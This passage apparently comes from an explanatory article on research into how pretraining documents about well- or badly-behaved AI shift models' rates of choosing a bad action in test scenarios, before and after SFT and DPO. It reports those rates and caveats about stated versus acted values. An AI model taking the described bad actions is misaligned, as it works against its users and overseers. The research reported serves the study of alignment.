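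The ordinary base model chose the bad action 45% of the time, and the model trained on little text about AI chose it 31% of the time. Adding documents about badly behaved AI raised the rate to 51%, while adding documents about well-behaved AI lowered it to 9%. On a second set of scenarios, for which the researchers had written no documents, the documents about well-behaved AI lowered the rate from 40% to 6%, but those about badly behaved AI had no effect.

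All four models then went through the same SFT on the Olmo 3 mix, followed by DPO. With a system message asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the ordinary model now chose the bad action 34% of the time, while the model trained on good documents chose it 9% of the time. The earlier text therefore still affected behaviour after two million chat examples.

After SFT and DPO, the model that had been trained on text about badly behaved AI did better than the ordinary model, contrary to the simple version of the theory. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model that represents bad behaviour more clearly may be easier to train away from it. The result could be consistent with the persona selection model, but that theory would not have predicted it.

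In these scenarios, the model also only chooses which of two described actions an assistant would take. Google DeepMind's Gemini models learned to state the intended values before they acted on them, so a good score could partly reflect knowledge of how an assistant should behave. Li and colleagues' email test is better evidence of how models act, because the models had to discover the temptation themselves. In that test, the documents worked far better combined with chat examples than alone.
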